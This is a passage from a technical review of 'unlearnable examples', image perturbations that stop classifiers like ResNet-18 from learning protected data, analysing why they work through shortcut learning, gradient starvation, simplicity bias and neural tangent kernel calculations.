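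$$x_i'=k_{y_i}*x_i,\qquad \delta_i=k_{y_i}*x_i-x_i.$$

The perturbation $\delta_i$ depends on the photograph, so it has no fixed pattern, but the type of blur predicts the label. In experiments, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.34% to 23.25% on CIFAR-10, and from 81.76% to 2.68% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

These blurs are much stronger than the other perturbations. Kim and Sandoval-Segura found an average Euclidean length of 6.63 for CUDA on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.99 for AR, 1.07 for OPS and 1.49 for EM. CUDA's largest change to any pixel value in an image averaged 0.54 of the brightness range, about 17 times the usual limit. The blur is visible.

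When Liu and colleagues limited CUDA's perturbations to 8/255, most of the effect disappeared. ResNet-18 reached 87.45% accuracy with cropping and mirroring, only 4 points below clean data, and 65.47% without augmentation, 18 points below. A class-specific blur can thus act as a shortcut, but within the normal budget it is a weak one, and cropping and mirroring weaken it further. CUDA's original score is a poor guide to how a blur compares with noise that obeys the limit.

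### Perturbations from a linear surrogate

Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a surrogate but makes it as simple as possible. The surrogate is a linear classifier without offsets, which gives class $k$ the score $s_k(x)=w_k\cdot x$. They first train it on the clean images and then fix its weights. Each perturbation starts as random noise and changes in small steps to reduce

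$$L(\delta_i)=0.9\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(s(\delta_i),y_i\big)+0.1\,L_{\text{KL}}\big(s(x_i-\delta_i),\text{uniform}\big).$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. Reducing it makes the perturbation alone easier for the surrogate to classify correctly. $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the surrogate's predicted probabilities are from uniform. Reducing it makes the image uninformative to the surrogate once the perturbation is subtracted. PIL releases these images, $x_i-\delta_i$, as its training set, so a network trains on photographs with less linear evidence for the right class, along with the pattern $-\delta_i$, which predicts the label.

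The method took 40.53 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about 27 minutes for EM and 11 hours for TAP. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77%, and four other deep networks scored between 14.05% and 20.32%. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's accuracy was 2.11%. A deep surrogate is therefore not needed to make perturbations that work against deep networks.

PIL tests separability less cleanly than LSP because its loss also weakens the evidence in the photograph. Liu and colleagues report that the method works well with a weight between 0.3 and 0.9 on $L_{\text{CE}}$. That range includes both parts of the loss, so it doesn't show whether either would be enough alone. They also found that training the surrogate first made the protection stronger than starting from random weights. They think this is because a trained surrogate can identify which image content to suppress. But training also changes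 the patterns that $L_{\text{CE}}$ produces, which could explain the improvement.

The gradient of $L_{\text{CE}}$ shows what those patterns look like. With $p_k$ for the probability that the surrogate assigns to class $k$ when it sees only the perturbation, the direction that reduces the loss is

$$-\nabla_\delta L_{\text{CE}}=w_y-\sum_k p_kw_k.$$

If the probabilities are nearly even at the start, this is the class's weight pattern minus the average pattern over all classes. It is about the same for every image in the class, so PIL noise probably has a large shared component, as in LSP.

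PIL subtracts the perturbation, so it adds the reverse, $\sum_k p_kw_k-w_y$, to the image. This direction raises the loss on the true label, so untargeted TAP with a linear surrogate would take a step of the same form, except that it would compute the probabilities from the image. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues show that the weights of a linear classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 resemble the classes. PIL noise may therefore carry some real image features, and its success fits the wrong-class-features explanation as well as the shortcut explanation.

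### Do the older methods work for the same reason?

Yu and colleagues take the success of LSP as confirmation that earlier methods also work by providing shortcuts. That does not follow, because a property can make data unlearnable without being the cause in every method whose perturbations have it.

A better test is to remove the linear signal from a method's data and see whether accuracy recovers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did this by fitting a linear classifier to the perturbed images, which gives one weight pattern for each of the ten classes. They then removed each image's components along these patterns and trained a new ResNet-18 on the resulting images. Clean data treated the same way gave 90.16% accuracy.

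Accuracy recovered almost completely for the simple constructions, rising from 10.03% to 90.37% for class-wise random noise, from 15.35% to 87.94% for OPS and from 25.75% to 87.99% for LSP. In these cases, the linear signal accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy.

Sample-wise EM recovered only partly, from 24.56% to 65.17%. TAP rose from 7.96% to 14.74%, and REM did not improve, although both sets of perturbations are linearly separable when measured alone. TAP and REM may work through something else, or the method may have removed the wrong directions, because the classifier was fitted to whole images and, for TAP and REM, had mostly learned the image content. Someone with access to the clean images could fit the classifier to the perturbations alone and remove the directions it learned. If a network trained on the result still failed on clean photographs, the linear signal could not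 be the whole explanation for TAP or REM.

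## What networks trained on perturbed data have learned

Removing the linear signal from TAP and REM data did not restore accuracy, so it is still unclear what a network learns from this data. One way to find out is to train a network on perturbed data and test it on images whose perturbation and content correspond to different labels.

### Moving perturbations to other pictures

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each kind of perturbed CIFAR-10 data. They then took each training photograph $x_i$, added the perturbation $\delta_j$ of a randomly chosen image, and counted how often the network predicted that image's label $y_j$. Because the photograph's own class matches $y_j$ one time in ten, a network that relied entirely on the photograph would score about 10%, and one that relied entirely on the perturbation would score 100%.

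Suppose the perturbation decides the label for a share $q$ of the images, and the network's answer is unrelated to the perturbation for the rest. The expected score is then

$$q+\frac{1-q}{10},$$

which gives a rough estimate of $q$ for each method. The table includes self-ensemble protection (SEP), which computes its noise from several versions of a surrogate saved while it trained on clean data.

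| Perturbation | Score on swapped images | Estimated $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| AR | 99.52% | 99% |
| PIL | 96.60% | 96% |
| LSP | 94.10% | 93% |
| NTGA | 88.96% | 88% |
| EM (sample-wise) | 44.41% | 38% |
| SEP | 27.12% | 19% |
| REM | 17.71% | 9% |
| TAP | 17.19% | 8% |

For AR, PIL, LSP and NTGA, the network has learned a link between perturbation and label that works on almost any picture. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with photographs the network had never seen, and the scores for AR, PIL, NTGA and REM changed by less than half a percentage point. The link therefore doesn't depend on memorising particular photographs. The network has learned hardly any such link for TAP and REM, even though they reduce test accuracy about as much as the others.

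Zhu, Yu and Gao ran a stricter version in which the perturbation and the photograph always came from different classes. They tested class-wise random noise, two patterns made of uniform blocks, both forms of EM, NTGA and AR. The network gave the perturbation's label at least 99.5% of the time and the photograph's true label at most 0.18% of the time. It also classified the perturbations correctly at least 99.98% of the time without a photograph, and did equally well with them on a plain grey background.

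Some of these links withstand noise better than others. Zhu, Yu and Gao also added random noise of up to 32/255, four times the usual limit on perturbation size, to the bare perturbations. The network correctly classified 89.38% of the sample-wise EM perturbations, but only 15.24% of the NTGA perturbations and 12.65% of the AR perturbations. The AR result makes sense if the network detects the rule that relates each pixel to its neighbours, because changing the pixels independently breaks that rule.

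The two papers' results for sample-wise EM differ, with 99.91% in the stricter test and 44.41% in the other. This may be partly because the networks differed to begin with. Zhu, Yu and Gao's network classified 10.00% of clean test images correctly, which is no better than guessing, while Liu and colleagues' network still classified 23.87% of the clean training images correctly. NTGA shows a smaller difference in the same direction. Evidently, perturbations with the same name can differ in strength between papers, or the training settings can differ.

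### Class-specific blurs

The same kind of test works for CUDA, the method that blurs each class with its own filter. Kim and Sandoval-Segura applied the filters to test photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on CUDA data classified 93.17% of the photographs correctly when the filter matched their class, and 6.38% when the filter was the next class's.

The second figure shows that the network did not just get better at recognising blurred photographs, since the wrong filter would then have worked nearly as well as the right one. Randomly chosen filters gave 14.88%, about what one would expect if one tenth of them matched and the rest did not.

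The other three methods they tried gave a similar contrast:

| Perturbation on the test photograph | CUDA | OPS | AR | Four uniform blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the photograph's class | 93.17% | 86.33% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Belongs to the next class | 6.38% | 0.86% | 0% | 0.25% |
| Belongs to a random class | 14.88% | 12.41% | 10.40% | 10.42% |

The AR test patterns were generated with each class's rule, so the network must have learned something about the rule and not just the patterns in its training set.

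Kim and Sandoval-Segura conclude that these networks learn the class perturbation "as opposed to any useful features from data". There is good evidence that the networks learn the perturbation, but it does not follow that they learn no useful features. The test only shows which cue has more influence on the answer when both are present. A network could compute useful features of the photograph and still give them almost no weight in its final answer.

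### Retraining only the last layer

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for such unused features in 2023 with deep feature reweighting, a technique developed for networks that rely on misleading cues. They trained a ResNet-18 on perturbed data for 60 passes and saved a copy after each one. For each copy, they froze the feature extractor $h$, which outputs 512 features per image, discarded the last layer and fitted a new one to 5,000 clean, correctly labeled training images:

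$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{5000}\mathcal{L}\big(W\,h(x_i)+b,\;y_i\big).$$

Only $W$ and $b$ change, so the new layer can use only what the frozen features already contain. If accuracy on clean test images is much higher than with an untrained feature extractor, training on the perturbed data must have improved the features.

The comparison with an untrained network is necessary because even random features are somewhat useful. With an untrained ResNet-18, the new last layer reached 35.97%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other convolutional networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and with a vision transformer (ViT). The figures below are the best test accuracies over all saved copies, in percent.

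| Feature extractor trained on | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 35.97 | 35.69 | 48.08 | 37.40 |
| TAP | 69.99 | 64.73 | 71.70 | 68.97 |
| Class-wise random noise | 66.79 | 72.08 | 62.19 | 55.58 |
| AR | 58.73 | 36.98 | 40.12 | 60.53 |
| NTGA | 57.12 | 56.03 | 61.24 | 60.53 |
| OPS | 47.70 | 39.63 | 52.02 | 56.04 |
| LSP | 43.31 | 40.86 | 58.22 | 50.95 |
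| REM | 41.02 | 39.13 | 40.59 | 49.10 |
| EM, sample-wise | 39.56 | 37.84 | 41.08 | 49.57 |
| EM, class-wise | 34.09 | 30.47 | 36.32 | 44.90 |

TAP provides the clearest evidence against the idea that these networks learn only shortcuts. Features learned from TAP data beat random features by more than 20 percentage points in all four networks. On SVHN they reached 87.06% accuracy, compared with 32.05% for random ones. They also kept improving during training, and those from the final ResNet-18 still gave nearly 70% accuracy, although the same network's accuracy before retraining had fallen below chance.

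With AR and class-wise random noise, however, ResNet-18 learned useful features only in the first few passes through the data, and later training degraded them. The high scores for these methods therefore come from copies of the network saved early in training, not from the final network. For AR, the gain also disappeared in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

Features learned from NTGA data improved throughout training, like those learned from TAP data, yet NTGA networks in the swap tests assigned nearly every label according to the perturbation. This suggests that a network can encode the picture while still labeling it by the perturbation. The evidence is limited, though, because the networks in the swap tests may have relied on the perturbation more heavily than the NTGA network in the reweighting experiment, which classified 40.78% of clean test images correctly even before its last layer was replaced.

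With EM and REM, the ResNet-18 features were about as good as random ones. The paper's 40% figure for the untrained ResNet-18 is approximate, so gains of three to five points mean little. These results are compatible with the network having learned only a shortcut. The vision transformer is an exception, since its features improved by at least 7 points on every dataset in the table.

### How much the retraining can prove

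The TAP network reached 70% after its last layer was retrained on 5,000 clean images. Liu and colleagues reached 68.78% by training a whole ResNet-18 on the same number of clean CIFAR-10 images, so someone with that many would gain almost nothing by starting from the TAP network and retraining only its last layer. The TAP result therefore does not show that the perturbed images are worth collecting, but it does show that the features improved, because the last layer alone could not have raised accuracy from 36% to 70%.

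Random weights are also a weak baseline. A network trained on photographs may learn general-purpose filters, such as edge and colour detectors, even if its labels are unrelated to what the pictures show. Such filters would raise the score even if the network had not learned what a cat or a ship looks like. A network trained on the same photographs with shuffled labels would be a better baseline. If its features scored far below 70%, more of the TAP gain would have to come from features related to the classes.

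A low score is not conclusive either, because it depends on how the network was trained. Zhu, Yu and Gao trained ResNet-18 on class-wise EM data at four learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and recorded the highest test accuracy during training. The best result was 49.03%, without any retraining on clean images, although the network ended at 10.01% at the usual rate. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got only 34.09% at best after reweighting, but they used a single learning rate and saved the network once per pass. The network can evidently learn something about the pictures from class-wise EM data under other settings, even if it doesn't retain it.

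Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also argue that every network learned something useful, since its test loss after retraining was always below the untrained network's 2.379. But assigning equal probability to each of ten classes gives a loss of about 2.303, so the untrained network did worse than guessing, which can happen when a last layer gives confident wrong answers. A lower loss may partly mean that the new last layer was less confident, so it is a poor measure of how much the features had improved.

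### Real features under the wrong label

The TAP results fit an older account of adversarial noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class. They called these patterns non-robust features, because a tiny change to the image can reverse them. On this view, noise that makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat works by adding faint patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

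Fowl and colleagues applied the idea to training data. If targeted TAP adds cat patterns to dog photographs, a network learns to label those patterns "dog" and then gives the same label to clean photographs of cats. The same happens for every other class, each paired with its own wrong class. If the network relied on these patterns alone, its accuracy on clean photographs would be close to zero.

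Test accuracy with targeted TAP was between 6.22% and 7.25% in the five networks that Fowl and colleagues tested. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images of each of its 10 classes, so a network whose answers were unrelated to the pictures would get about 10% right, however often it chose each label. With 10,000 test images, chance would rarely move that figure by more than 0.6 points. A network that scores 7% must therefore be using the content of the pictures in a way that steers it away from the correct label. Learning a meaningless marker would not have this effect, because clean test photographs don't contain the marker.

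Fowl and colleagues tested the account by giving each perturbed image the wrong label that the surrogate had assigned to it, so a dog picture with cat noise was labeled "cat". Networks trained on these images did almost as well on clean photographs as networks trained on clean data. If the noise had been an arbitrary marker, the networks would have learned to answer "cat" when they saw the marker, and would still have failed on real cats. Training on visible dogs labeled "cat" should have made them do even worse. The networks must have learned from the noise something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of cats.

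The account could also explain why targeted noise did much more damage than untargeted noise on the full ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues found that untargeted noise can push images into relatively few wrong classes. They suggest that the network may ignore this noise, because features from a few classes are of little help in telling a thousand labels apart. Targeted noise pairs each class with a different wrong class, so the noise helps distinguish all the labels.

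Accuracy below chance does not show which wrong labels the network gives. If the account is right, most errors under targeted noise should follow the pairing used to make the noise. A network trained on noise that pairs cats with dogs should label cats as dogs, but not dogs as cats unless the pairing also runs that way. Liu and colleagues mention this kind of error for SEP, whose network maps one class to another. SEP, like TAP, also scored low in the swap test.

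The low swap scores are consistent with the account. When TAP noise from a dog picture is added to a photograph of a truck, the result contains faint cat features from the noise and truck features from the photograph, and the network has learned a wrong label for both. The noise was strong enough to change the surrogate's classification of the dog picture, but it won't necessarily outweigh the features of a truck.

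The reweighting result also fits this explanation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute TAP's high score to features that networks really use for classification. If the network has learned to detect cats and trucks but has attached the wrong labels to them, a new last layer can attach the right ones.

### One kind of shortcut or several

The usual definition of a shortcut covers at least two mechanisms of failure. AR, LSP and OPS add a marker that is missing from clean photographs, so the network lacks the cue it relied on when it is tested on them. TAP adds features that clean photographs do contain, but with a different label, so the network uses them and gets the wrong answer. The two mechanisms lead to different errors, and only the second leads to accuracy well below chance.

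REM doesn't fit either description. Its perturbations have little effect when added to a different image, and a ResNet-18 trained on REM data learns features only slightly better than random. The network's accuracy on clean images stays above 20%, so there is no sign of systematically reversed labels.

Yet the network has learned a cue that carries over to new images, rather than simply memorising its training images. Zhu, Yu and Gao trained a network on REM images after adding half the brightness range to every pixel value, and tested it on other REM images without the shift. It got 99.40% right, compared with 42.12% for a network trained and tested the same way on clean images, so the cue also survives a large change in brightness. Since the cue mostly fails when a perturbation is moved to another image, it may depend on how the perturbation combines with the image it was made for. Nobody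 has tested this directly, and the two experiments used separately trained networks.

The swap results also weaken the case that linear separability explains TAP and REM. A linear classifier can sort both kinds of perturbation almost perfectly when given the perturbations alone. If a ResNet-18 relied on the same linear signal, the signal should still have a strong influence when the perturbation is added to a different photograph, because the perturbation itself is unchanged. The new photograph could interfere with the signal and cause some loss, but the perturbation decided the label on only an estimated 8% of images for TAP and 9% for REM.

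## How gradients favour a shortcut over image content

Many networks trained on unlearnable data learn to label images by the perturbation, even though the object in each image is intact and also predicts the label. The usual explanation is that once a network can label the training images from the perturbation alone, its loss is low, so the gradient updates for learning the object become very small.

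### The "nothing to learn" account

Huang and colleagues gave the first version of this explanation in 2021. EM noise brings an image's loss close to zero, which leaves almost no gradient, so the network learns almost nothing from the image. They thought that class-wise and sample-wise noise worked differently. A class-wise pattern correlates with the label, and the network lowers its loss by learning that correlation. They argued that sample-wise noise has no explicit correlation with the label, so it must work by making the loss on each image too small for the image to affect training.

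But sample-wise EM perturbations are linearly separable, so the correlation exists there too.

The account also leaves out how a new network reaches a low loss. EM noise lowers the loss of the surrogate, whose weights were trained alongside it. Someone else's network starts from random weights, so its loss on the perturbed images starts at the level of guessing and can't fall until the network learns something. If it learns the noise first, it may then have nothing left to learn, which is more plausible than the claim that the images never gave it anything to learn.

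*Robust Unlearnable Examples* extends the low-loss account to adversarial training. It reports that the small changes adversarial training makes to EM images can raise their loss considerably, and suggests that this is why the network learns from them again. But the changes might instead work by hiding the noise, so the result doesn't show that low loss made the images unlearnable.

A low surrogate loss cannot be the general cause of unlearnability, because TAP makes data unlearnable while raising that loss. But a new network trained on TAP images fits them almost perfectly, so its own loss falls during training. A general explanation based on gradients has to account for that fall.

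### The calculation for logistic regression

Logistic regression is a classifier with a single layer of weights $w$, which makes its gradient easy to write down. Take two classes with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The classifier gives the correct label the probability

$$p=\sigma(y\,w\cdot x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the loss is $-\log p$. The gradient for one example is

$$\nabla_w\mathcal{L}=-\,y\,x\,\sigma(-y\,w\cdot x).$$

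Training moves the weights against the gradient, so each example pushes them in the direction $y\,x$. The multiplier $\sigma(-y\,w\cdot x)=1-p$ scales this push and is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label.

If all weights start at zero, the multiplier is ½ for every example. The first push on the weight for pixel value $j$, averaged over $n$ images, is then

$$\frac12\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{ij}.$$

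This is half the average agreement between that pixel value and the label.

Suppose each of the two classes has 5,000 images, and the noise changes every pixel value by $+8/255$ or $-8/255$. If the noise is class-wise, with pattern $v$ for one class and $-v$ for the other, then $y_i\delta_i=v$ for every image and the noise contributes $v/2$ to the first push. If the two classes instead have unrelated random patterns, the push from the noise is about 70% as long. If each image gets its own random noise, the signs are unrelated to the labels and mostly cancel, so the average of $y_i\delta_i$ over the 10,000 images is typically about a hundredth the size of $v$. This explains why class-wise random noise does more damage than sample-wise random noise.

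The push from class-wise noise is only about 0.016 for each weight, but it acts on 3,072 weights at once. The whole pattern has a length of

$$\|v\|=\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74.$$

If every weight has size $c$ and the same sign as the pattern, the pattern adds $3072\times\frac{8}{255}\,c\approx96c$ to the score. If the signs are unrelated to the pattern, the contributions mostly cancel and the total is typically about $1.7c$. Changes too small to notice in any one pixel can therefore add up to a strong signal.

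Some features of the photographs can get a larger first gradient update than the perturbation. If a pixel is on average 0.1 brighter in one class than in the other, its agreement with the label is 0.05, compared with 0.031 for the perturbation. But brightness varies greatly within a class, so this cue points to the wrong label for many images, while the perturbation always points to the right one.

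As the weights align with the perturbation, $p$ rises for all the training images. When $p$ reaches 0.99, the multiplier has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01. The same multiplier applies to everything in the image, so the content now contributes one fiftieth as much to each weight update as it did at the start. With ten classes, the multiplier starts at about 0.9, so the drop is about ninetyfold.

We can also estimate how much the classifier learns about the content before this happens. Let $S$ be the running total of step size times multiplier. If the perturbation accounts for nearly all of the score, the weights contain $S\,v$ and the perturbation contributes $S\|v\|^2$ to the score. A probability of 0.99 requires a score of $\ln 99\approx4.6$, and $\|v\|^2\approx3.02$, so $S\approx1.5$. By then, each content feature has a weight of about 1.5 times its agreement with the label.

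Halving the perturbation budget divides $\|v\|^2$ by four, so $S$ reaches about 6 and the content gets four times as much total push. This could help explain why class-wise random noise at half the usual budget did almost no harm to ResNet-18, although the model used here is too simple to predict accuracy.

The push on unreliable content can even reverse. Take a feature with the value $+1$ or $-1$ that points to the right class in 70% of images. Without a perturbation, logistic regression settles on a weight of $b=\ln(7/3)\approx0.85$ for it. Once the perturbation has made the classifier confident on every image, the images with the highest remaining loss are the 30% for which the feature points the wrong way. These now count for more in the average, and the push on the feature is zero when

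$$0.7\,e^{-b}=0.3\,e^{b},\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\tfrac12\ln(7/3)\approx0.42.$$

If the classifier learned the feature before the perturbation took over, training would therefore undo up to half of that progress.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this kind of competition. It analyses a class with two features, one present in every example and the other in only some. The frequent feature reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly. Unlearnable data is similar, because every image contains a perturbation, while a particular piece of content, such as a ship's mast, appears in only some.

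Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a formal definition. They study very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of the weights during training, and break the training data down into features of different strengths. Let $s_1$ be the strength of feature 1 and $z_2^*$ the fully trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

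$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0,$$

which means that strengthening feature 1 weakens the response to feature 2. They prove that this happens for two slightly coupled features whenever feature 1 is the stronger. Features are coupled here if the same training examples contain both, so that fitting one changes the loss that remains for the other. The proof covers only two classes and two features, although they argue that the same reasoning extends to more.

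A slight change in the data can be enough to make a network rely on a shortcut. In a small example, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After a slight shift made the classes separable by a line, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other optimisers and common forms of regularisation did not bring back the curved boundary.

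They also tested a remedy, spectral decoupling, on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Spectral decoupling adds a term to the loss that penalises large outputs. This stops the network from becoming very confident from one feature, so the gradient for other features stays larger. The colour of a digit matched its label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test set.

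Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The network trained with spectral decoupling still relied on colour when no digit was visible, so it had learned the shapes in addition to the colour. This supports the idea that small gradients had kept the ordinary network from using the shapes.

The result may not carry over to unlearnable data. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty, and their main experiments don't include the perturbations that make data unlearnable. The colours also predicted the wrong label for a tenth or more of the training images, so learning the shapes helped the network classify those images. If a perturbation predicts the right label for every image, the network can classify them all without learning the shapes.

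Longer training may not solve the problem, even though the gradient for the content never quite reaches zero. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied a linear task with a shortcut that was right for most examples and another feature that was always right. Training continued until the loss was around $10^{-9}$, so it had not stalled early. The model still relied more on the shortcut and memorised the examples for which the shortcut was wrong.

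They attribute this to training moving towards the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. If the shortcut takes larger values than the other feature, a small weight on it moves the examples a long way from the boundary. Unlearnable data makes the shortcut even easier to rely on, because there are no exceptions to memorise.

### Simple features and available features

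Related research examines which features networks use when several would each be enough to classify the data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature alone. A feature that needs only one straight boundary is simpler than one whose classes alternate in several bands.

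In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Networks trained on these images, including a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, relied only on the digit. Replacing the photographs with random ones from the dataset had no effect on their predictions, although GoogLeNet classified the cars and trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

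Networks still relied on the simple feature when it was less accurate than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues built data in which a linear feature could predict 95% of labels and each of several complex features could predict all of them. Fully connected networks used only the linear feature and reached about 95% test accuracy, though they could learn the complex features perfectly when the linear one was removed.

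These experiments show that a network can ignore intact and useful content, but a digit is much easier to see than a perturbation. This difference matters for adversarial training, because a change of 8/255 per pixel can cancel a faint perturbation but can't erase a digit. Adversarial training restores most of the accuracy on EM data, but it did not make the networks of Shah and colleagues use the complex features.

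Their theorem is also limited to a network with one hidden layer, artificial data and the hinge loss, which is exactly zero for examples that the network classifies correctly with enough confidence. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work relied on partly artificial images because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

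In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They created data with two hidden features, a reliable "core" feature and a shortcut, and made the shortcut more available by increasing its scale. A network with nonlinear units preferred the more available feature when both were equally predictive. When the difference in scale was large enough, it preferred the shortcut even if the shortcut was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias.

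They found the same preference in a ResNet-18 trained on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. When the shortcut shape was larger, the network relied on it too much, even if its colour predicted the label less reliably than the other shape's. Most perturbations predict every training label. They are extremely faint, which makes them less available to the network, but they also cover the whole image, which makes them more available.

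Hermann and colleagues also derive a formula for very wide two-layer networks with ReLU units. Feature $i$ has scale $a_i$ and, before scaling, an average of $+\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other. A larger $\mu_i$ makes the feature more predictive. If $\zeta_i$ measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to the scale of feature $i$, then

$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|\ \propto\ a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2.$$

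The network therefore favours the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. This product is the feature's average agreement with the label, which also determines the first push in logistic regression. The formula shows which feature the network favours but not by how much. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, and the formula relies on an approximation of the network's behaviour.

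Their theorem implies no preference in a linear network, and the linear models they trained were nearly unbiased. The linear model of Puli and colleagues did rely on a shortcut, but it was trained on a limited set of examples until it had memorised the exceptions, whereas the theorem describes idealised learning from a whole distribution. The size of the preference in a linear model seems to depend on such details.

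If nonlinear networks generally have a stronger bias than linear ones, the logistic-regression calculation underestimates how strongly deep networks favour the perturbation. That would fit the finding that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable data can reach higher test accuracy than deep networks.

Availability is hard to measure separately from predictivity in real data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label increased, so a high score may partly reflect how well the feature predicts the label. The paper's measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

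### Approximating training with a kernel

The neural tangent kernel extends this analysis from the first step to the whole of training. For two images, it is

$$K(x_i,x_j)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta)\big],$$

where the average is over random starting weights. The kernel is large if a training step on one image also changes the output for the other. In an extremely wide network it barely changes during training, which makes it possible to calculate the network's output at any time $t$ without training it. With squared error as the loss and step size $\eta$, the average output on a set of validation images $V$ after training on the dataset $D$ is

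$$\bar f_t(V)=K_{VD}\,K_{DD}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K_{DD}t}\big)\,Y_D.$$

$K_{DD}$ contains the kernel value for each pair of training images, $K_{VD}$ contains it for each pair of a validation image and a training image, and $Y_D$ lists the training labels.

NTGA replaces the inner level of the two-level objective with this formula. The data's owner chooses a time $t$, calculates the loss on the validation images, and changes the perturbations in small steps to raise that loss while staying within the budget.

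The formula also shows why a shared pattern is learned quickly. Each eigenvector of $K_{DD}$ assigns an output to each training image, and by time $t$ the network has learned a share $1-e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of it, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The network therefore learns eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues faster.

For a linear model, the kernel is $x_i\cdot x_j$. If the noise is $v$ for one class and $-v$ for the other, it adds $y_iy_j\|v\|^2$ to each entry. This increases the kernel in the direction of the labels by $n\|v\|^2$, or about 30,000 for 10,000 images with $\|v\|^2\approx 3$. Random noise drawn separately for each image adds about 3 in that direction on average. This 10,000-fold difference is the square of the hundredfold difference in the first gradient step.

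NTGA's perturbations fit this calculation. Their average cosine similarity within a class is 0.78, so the method comes close to giving each class a single pattern, even though it can generate a different one for every image.

To compare NTGA with newer methods, Hapuarachchi and Xiong fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of CIFAR-10 perturbed by each method. NTGA lowered test accuracy to 55.32%. EM (30.76%), OPS (32.21%) and LSP (47.30%) lowered it further, while AR (57.95%) and error-maximizing noise (76.56%) lowered it less. Because the network was pretrained, these figures aren't comparable with those for networks trained from scratch.

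They also found that adversarial training and simple image transformations defeat NTGA, and they note that NTGA is slow to compute. In an earlier comparison they cite, NTGA took 5.2 hours and error-maximizing noise took about half an hour.

OPS and LSP don't simulate training, yet both did more damage in this comparison than a method that does. Either finding effective perturbations doesn't require a good simulation of training, or the kernel is a poor approximation of how ordinary convolutional networks learn. The kernel's features stay fixed, while those of an ordinary network change during training. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

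### How accuracy changes during training

If the network learns some image content before the perturbation takes over, its accuracy on clean images should rise early in training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that, with AR and class-wise random noise, test accuracy peaked early and then fell to chance.

Huang and colleagues saw something similar when they perturbed the ships from CIFAR-10 and added them to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. The network recognised about 60% of clean ships early in training but lost this ability by the end. They suspected that ships share features with some of the CIFAR-100 classes. In another experiment, they computed class-wise noise on ImageNet and applied it to CIFAR-10. The networks learned some useful features during the first pass through the data before their accuracy dropped to around 10%.

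*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) describes the same two phases, in which networks first learn both the content and the perturbation, then only the perturbation. It also tests a training procedure that adjusts each layer's learning rate when an indicator detects that the network has begun to learn the perturbation. This recovers accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the layers can continue learning from the content if training keeps them from fitting the perturbation. The early layers mattered most.

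*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) tracked the weights of a model small enough to plot, a single linear layer with 12 inputs and 10 outputs, as it trained on 5,000 artificial examples with OPS perturbations. The weights first moved toward the best solution for clean data, then gradually moved away from it. The paper also reports that weights change more slowly, and by less, when a model trains on perturbed data than on clean data.

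The logistic-regression calculation predicts a path of this shape if the content strongly influences the weights early and the perturbation dominates later. It also predicts smaller weight changes once the loss is low. But this is only one artificial example, and the plot shows two of the 120 directions in which the layer's weights can move.

Starvation alone doesn't explain why accuracy falls all the way to chance, because a smaller gradient slows learning but doesn't erase what the network has already learned. The partial reversal in the logistic-regression example doesn't erase it either, since a weight of 0.42 still has the correct sign.

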